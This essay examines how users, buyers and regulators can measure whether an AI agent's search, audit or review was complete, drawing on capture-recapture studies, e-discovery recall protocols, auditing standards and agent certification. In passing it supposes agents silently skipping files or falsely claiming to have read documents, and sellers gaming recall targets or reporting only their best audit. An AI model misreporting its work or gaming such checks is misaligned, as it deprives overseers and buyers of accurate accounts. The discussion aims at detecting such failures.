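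With two inspectors, the type of formula used in the bug example gave estimates 45% too low. If the estimate of 60 bugs were also 45% too low, the program would have about 109 bugs, and the two searches would have found 46% of them.

Correcting the estimates for past errors did not solve the problem. Briand and colleagues tried multiplying each estimate by a factor based on the other documents. This improved the median but made the estimates vary more, and the estimates for many documents were still badly wrong. They also cite a study in which inspectors' guesses about how many defects they had found had a median error of zero. This result differs surprisingly from that of the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment, and it shows that a formula is not always better than asking the people who did the work.

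The direction of the bias varies. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) used documents from a student project with defects that nobody had planted. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the first ten years of research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most studies recommended the same formula as Briand and colleagues, but that the field needed more practical experience with it.

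### Tests with language models

Running the same agent twice is the easiest way to get two searches, but the runs are unlikely to be independent. Cloudflare, which uses models to scan its own code, warns that a single model tends to look at code the same way each time. Using different models may not fully solve this. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine models judging the same questions gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

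A study by the security company Snyk (2026) suggests that some bugs can be much easier to find than others. Snyk ran Claude models five times on the same code with the same instructions. The models reported 161 problems that Snyk's own scanner had not listed. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. If all the problems were equally likely to appear in a run, and half of them appeared only once, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all five. Some of the 161 may be false alarms, which would add to the error.

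Combining a model with a different kind of tool makes the searches less alike, but can leave them with no findings in common. According to *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the paper on the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the unsafe database queries that the scanner had listed, but none of the cases where another website could trick a user's browser into sending a request. Estimating each type of bug separately would help with the first type, but for the second the formula would divide by zero because the searches don't overlap.

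The most careful test with agents, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), counted their actions instead of bugs. It replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the software that delivered two of the logs. A third source was the final state of the system, which shows any change the agent didn't later undo or overwrite. With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

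Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same interruption had affected both logs, so they were missing many of the same actions. The estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

The method can fail without any sign of it in the estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose the actions that the final state could not show. The intervals barely widened, but only 19% to 25% of them contained the true number. Theodoro therefore concludes that users have to judge whether the method will work by examining how the sources were produced. For bugs, the user would have to consider which ones both searches are likely to miss.

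Theodoro also mentions VSAT, a 2026 method that applies capture-recapture to security audits by language models, and a project that used capture-recapture to count labelling errors. The project's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count. None of this shows how accurate capture-recapture is for bugs that agents find.

Agents may not apply the method correctly themselves. In one task in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had to use capture-recapture to estimate how many different documents a collection of sources held. It named the method but scaled up a small sample instead, and gave one source 100 documents. A related formula uses the number of documents seen exactly once and exactly twice. For that source, 391 different documents had turned up, 336 of them once and 51 twice:

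391 + 336² ÷ (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

A capture-recapture estimate is therefore better evidence that a search is incomplete than that it is complete. If someone has confirmed the findings and matched them carefully, and the searchers did not specialise, the estimated total is more likely to be too low than too high. An estimated completeness of 50% is then a good reason to keep searching, but an estimate of 95% is weak evidence that the search is finished.

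### Which tasks can have a number

The table ranks five common tasks by how well a user can measure completeness. The ratings come from the arguments above because nobody appears to have compared the three methods across these tasks.

| Task | Written list | Planted items | Two searches | Best available number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search in a fixed collection | Not needed | Possible, but a random sample is better | Possible, but a random sample is better | Recall, from a random sample |
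| Code migration | Good, if software builds the list | Fair, for testing whether the program still works | Rarely needed | Share of listed uses converted |
| Literature review | Fair | Fair, using known papers | Fair, if the searches use different sources | Recall among the records retrieved |
| Security audit | Fair, for types of attack and places to check | Fair | Poor, except as a warning | Share of planted bugs found |
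| Open-ended research | Poor | Poor | Poor | None |

In a code migration, the list can show that no use of the old function remains, but checking that the program still behaves as it should requires tests. The user can plant faults to see whether the tests detect them.

A literature review has a fixed collection once the database searches have returned, say, 8,000 records. The user can then sample the records that the agent rejected, just as in a legal case, but the sample cannot include papers that the searches never retrieved. Searching a second database gives a rough idea of how many papers the first search missed. However, both databases may index the same well-known journals and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the review look more complete than it is.

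An auditor cannot give a defensible figure for the share of all vulnerabilities that a security audit found, but can report which parts of the program the agent examined, which types of attack it tried and how many planted bugs it found. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) is instead about how likely an undiscovered defect is to affect someone. That probability may be more useful than a count of defects for ordinary reliability, but less useful for security, because attackers look for the rare conditions that ordinary users never meet.

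Open-ended research has no defensible completeness figure. If someone asks an agent to find ways to improve a battery, there is no agreed set of ideas to find, and two researchers may not agree on whether two ideas are the same. The user can still test what the agent found. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose fixing the task, budget and stopping rules before the agent starts, then checking its result on hidden data. They also give fresh agents the same starting information, without the original agent's measurements, to see whether they can match its result. In two tests, none of 96 fresh agents could, which puts the chance that another would below 4.7% with 99% confidence. This is evidence that the original agent's experiments contributed something, but it does not show how many better ideas the agent missed.

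## Who could set and enforce a completeness standard for agents

A recall figure is the searcher's assessment of its own work, and it matters in court because other people can act on it. The requesting party has a motive to look for gaps. A lawyer has signed to certify that the response followed a reasonable inquiry. A judge can order the producing party to search further and can sanction anyone who breaks the rules.

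Few of them are present when a company uses an AI agent. The table compares a lawsuit with three other situations, but only roughly, because contracts and filing rules vary.

| | Lawsuit | Company uses an agent itself | Company buys an agent's work | Company files an agent's work with a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants to find gaps? | Requesting party | Often nobody | Buyer | Regulator |
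| Who vouches for the work? | Lawyer | Often nobody | Seller, if the contract says so | Company officer, for some filings |
| Who can order more work? | Judge | Manager | Buyer, if the contract allows it | Regulator, within its legal powers |
| What is the penalty? | Court sanctions | None, apart from the harm done | Refund or damages, if the contract provides them | Fines, if the law provides them |

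A company that uses an agent for its own work can cheaply order more work from it at any time. But the manager who delegated the job usually wants it finished, and nobody else may be looking for gaps. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents, suggested a partial remedy to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends that people who neither built nor run a high-risk system challenge its test plan and pass marks, and that internal auditors then check its controls. The same people could draw and label a validation sample, though they would gain less from finding a gap than an opponent in a lawsuit would.

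A buyer has a stronger motive to check the work. It often owns the files, so it can sample what the agent left out without asking anyone, but it may need a contract to get the record of the agent's actions or to make the seller redo the work.

A regulator, like a requesting party, knows much less about a company's files than the company does. The closest existing model is the Federal Trade Commission's rule for merger investigations, which requires companies that use technology-assisted review (TAR) to provide recall statistics. The commission would presumably expect the same figures if an agent did the review, but the rule covers only documents that companies hand over in those investigations.

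### What the existing certificate for agents covers

AIUC decides whether to issue its certificate, AIUC-1, after outside auditors assess a company's controls and AIUC tests the agent. The British standards organisation BSI is one of the auditors, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Three descriptions of AIUC-1 mention no check for unfinished work, so an agent could apparently pass and still skip a third of its files without saying so. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, from a company that sells voice agents, lists only four reliability requirements: safeguards against invented outputs, limits on unsafe use of tools, and outside testing of each. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that the testing must happen at least every three months. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, also describes tests for leaked data, harmful outputs and attempts to manipulate the agent. Sigman works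 for an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 assessments, so he has little reason to leave out a check that would help sell them.

No published standard appears to require sampling to check whether agents finished their work. But AIUC-1 is only one scheme, and private contracts, insurance policies or other regulators may require it.

An outside auditor could add a completeness check, but would need to be independent. AIUC writes the standard, helps customers fix problems, runs the tests and issues the certificate. It discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence".

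A certificate for the agent would also not be enough. AIUC itself argues that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up the system properly, and it recommends a new assessment after any important change to the model, instructions, tools or data. Even an unchanged agent may search differently the next time, so one complete search does not show that the next will be complete. Grossman and Cormack make a similar distinction for legal software by comparing it to surgery, where a hospital should choose a procedure that has worked on similar patients and still test each patient afterwards.

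### Who could add a completeness check

Customers could set a standard soonest, because a contract needs only the buyer's and seller's agreement. It could define the items, require the seller to freeze the results, let the buyer draw the sample, and set a pass mark and a remedy. A large company could probably get these terms, but a small one usually has to accept the seller's standard contract.

An insurer that paid for missed items would have a financial reason to demand a sample. But it would learn slowly which agents were risky, because customers don't make claims for omissions they haven't noticed. And if many customers used the same model, one weakness could produce many claims at once. AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks and regulators to track such shared dependence.

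Public bodies already advise on testing AI applications. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, includes guidance on what scores are good enough in different contexts. It covers tests run before an application goes live, whereas a completeness sample is taken after a particular job. The tests that AI developers report in their system cards also come before release, and the developers run them on their own models.

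Someone also has to stop the party seeking a certificate from reporting only its best result. Ning and colleagues' protocol for certifying discoveries by AI agents is designed for claimants who may try to cheat. An independent authority would approve the test in advance, keep the hidden data and hold records that reveal any unreported attempts. Every audit, including any the claimant abandoned, would use up part of a fixed allowance for error. But Ning and colleagues ran their own audits and issued no formal certificates, because no such authority had reviewed the audits.

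### The nearest thing to a standard in e-discovery

Legal discovery has not solved this problem either. In 2020, Grossman and Cormack found no certifying body and did not expect one soon. They wanted software companies, regulators and lawyers to test products together.

The International Organization for Standardization published an e-discovery standard in 2017. Some lawyers feared it would replace their judgment. The Future Society and IEEE think its requirements are too general for that and work better as a list of topics to consider.

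Their own 2023 model protocol is more specific. It is a draft court order that the two sides can adopt or change, and it draws partly on the *Broiler Chicken* order. Before the review, the producing party names its tool, describes the process in general terms and points to evidence that it has worked elsewhere. The party also identifies the people accountable for the results and gives their qualifications.

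After the review, lawyers chosen by the producing party label the samples blind. The producing party discloses the size of each group, the size of each sample and the number of responsive documents in each sample, so its opponent can recalculate recall and the margin of error. It also hands over the responsive documents from the samples, unless they are privileged. If estimated recall is at least 75%, "the Parties agree, and the Court should find" that the result supports the review. The parties agree on this threshold before they know the estimate, although an important missed document can still require more work.

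The default sample of 3,400 excluded documents suits a collection in which 5% to 7% of documents are responsive. If fewer than 1% are responsive, the recommended sample rises to 12,050. Labelling that many documents takes roughly 480 to 600 hours, and the margin of error on recall could still easily exceed ten percentage points.

If the sample reveals a problem, the producing party chooses how to fix it. If the missed documents have something identifiable in common, the party needs only a narrow test of the fix. If they are scattered and varied, it normally has to repeat the whole validation.

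The protocol has two weaknesses that would matter more for agents. First, the producing party does not have to show its opponent any documents it labelled irrelevant, so the opponent could not directly detect a narrow reading of a request. The judges in *Winfield* and *Uber* allowed the other side to look for this problem. Second, the protocol relies on lawyers not to draw several samples and report the best one. As an optional safeguard, the producing party can disclose the list of sampled documents before anyone labels them.

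A company selling an agent's work may have no lawyer whose licence is at stake, so that safeguard should be compulsory. Suppose the seller needs an estimated recall of 75% to pass, but true recall is 70%. With samples like those in the contract audit, the seller would pass about one time in ten. If it secretly drew five sets of samples and reported the best, it would pass about four times in ten.

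ACEDS's *The Future Society and IEEE Publish Model ESI Protocol and Guidelines* describes the protocol as a way to help parties establish whether advanced review tools are trustworthy. It is unknown how many parties have used it. Court orders adopting it are hard to find, though parties could borrow its terms without naming it.

### Choosing a threshold by its consequences

The Future Society and IEEE think lawyers are right not to have an agreed minimum recall, because cases differ so much. They give two reasons for starting at 75%. The first is that it is difficult but achievable. In the TREC tests, seven of 53 entries reached it between 2008 and 2010, and 21 of the 34 best runs reached it in 2015 with precision of at least 50%. The second is that documents in a lawsuit tend to repeat one another, so the missing quarter usually adds little new information.

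Neither reason applies well to agents. In the MExAS experiment, a cheap model that read everything averaged 81% recall, so 75% may be an easy target for some searches. Contracts also do not repeat one another the way emails do, so if an agent misses a contract with an exclusivity clause, the user will probably not learn of that commitment from another contract.

The guidelines that accompany The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* explain that a validation sample cannot define what the search was supposed to achieve. The law defines that goal in a lawsuit, but the user has to define it for most agent tasks.

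Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors of US public companies start with the tolerable misstatement, which is how much error could remain in an account without making the financial statements materially wrong. For example, the limit might be $50,000 for an account of $1 million. If a sample suggests total errors of $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true total is below the limit. If it suggests $45,000, the risk is probably too high, because the true total could easily exceed $50,000.

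A user could set a limit for an agent in the same way. Suppose a company wants to find every contract that renews automatically, and each one the agent misses costs $2,000 on average. If the company can bear a loss of $100,000, it can tolerate 50 misses. That requires a recall of 75% if the collection has 200 such contracts and 97.5% if it has 2,000. In the larger collection, a fixed target of 75% would allow 500 misses and a loss of $1 million. To show with 95% confidence that the agent missed no more than 50 among 48,000 excluded contracts, the company would need to label about 2,740 of them, even if none of those turned out to renew automatically.

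Some contracts could cost far more than $2,000. Auditors individually examine any item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself, and sample only the rest. The company could likewise have people read its 100 most valuable contracts, whatever the agent reported about them.

Several other auditing rules would suit agents:

- **Unreadable items.** If auditors cannot examine a sampled item, they consider whether treating it as wrong would change their conclusion. A user could do the same with contracts that are too poorly scanned to read.
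- **Items missing from the list.** Auditors cannot find unrecorded sales by checking recorded ones, so they might start from shipping documents instead. A user who doubts that the list of contracts is complete could start from payments to suppliers.
- **Dishonesty.** Discovering fraud ordinarily leads auditors to consider wider implications than discovering a mistake does. If an agent claimed to have read a contract it never opened, the user should doubt the rest of its report too.

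Auditors' percentages are less suitable. When auditors test whether staff followed a procedure, such as getting approval for payments, they may tolerate a failure rate of 5%, or 10% if they have other evidence. These rates resemble an elusion rate. In the contract audit, an elusion rate of 5% would mean the agent missed about 2,380 contracts, more than the 2,280 it found.

A buyer can also make two kinds of mistake: rejecting complete work or accepting incomplete work. PCAOB treats rejecting a correct account as mainly a waste of effort, because further checks will usually reveal the mistake. Accepting a wrong account is worse, because the error remains. The difference is greater for agents, since repeating a search may cost a few dollars while an accepted omission may stay hidden for years. The pass mark should therefore be higher than the recall the buyer needs. If the buyer needs 75% and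 wants at most a 5% chance of accepting less, the recall estimated from the samples in the contract audit would have to be about 82%. The model legal protocol is more lenient, because it compares the estimate itself with 75%.

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion. By that test, an agent often needs much higher recall than a lawyer. In the contract audit, a lawyer would have to read for roughly three hours to find each relevant contract among the unopened ones. If a cheap model recognised them all, it could find them for about six cents each, excluding the cost of checking the results.

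In a security audit, the harm from each miss can justify a much higher target. Suppose a program has 40 vulnerabilities, and each one the audit misses has an independent 5% chance of being exploited within a year. An audit that finds 75% leaves ten, and the chance that an attacker exploits at least one is about 40%. An audit that finds 95% leaves two, which lowers the chance to about 10%. Since nobody knows the real number of vulnerabilities, a contract would have to set its target for something measurable, such as the share of planted bugs found.

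### Should the two sides negotiate the standard?

The best argument for negotiation is that the two sides know how much harm a miss would do. No standards body could know that one company can tolerate 50 missed renewals and another cannot tolerate any. The parties can also agree to pay less for a less thorough search, or choose a measure that suits the task. A side that has accepted a test in advance has less reason to dispute the result, as the parties in *Cerebras* presumably hoped. In a foreword to the model protocol, the retired magistrate judge John Facciola predicts that judges will welcome agreements that let them check a search objectively.

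But an agreement can also create disputes. *The Perils Of Digital Data Protocols* (Paskowitz, Kenney and Jackson, 2025) quotes a Florida federal court on a protocol that was supposed to make discovery more efficient: "that certainly has not been the situation in this case". Bargaining also costs too much for most agent tasks, since neither side will pay lawyers to negotiate how to check a $25 search.

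The stronger side may also write the terms. EDRM, an e-discovery industry group, is drafting another model agreement. On its project page, *ESI Protocol*, EDRM asks for more people who represent requesting parties, because many of its active members work with large firms or companies that are more often on the defence side. A model contract for agents could have the same problem if AI companies did most of the drafting, because they would probably know more than their customers about which tests their agents can pass.

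The most serious objection is that people may aim for the agreed number instead of complete work. A seller who must reach 80% recall could stop there even if more items remained to be found, or could pad the list with doubtful items to reach it. A developer could train an agent on the kind of collection that auditors use, which would improve its audit scores more than its ordinary work.

Buyers can limit these problems by keeping the sample hidden, setting a minimum precision and reading the missed items as well as counting them. They could also pay for important items found beyond the target. Small buyers would need someone else to write these terms. A public model contract with default thresholds for common tasks would help, especially if customers' representatives helped draft it and large buyers could still negotiate stricter terms.
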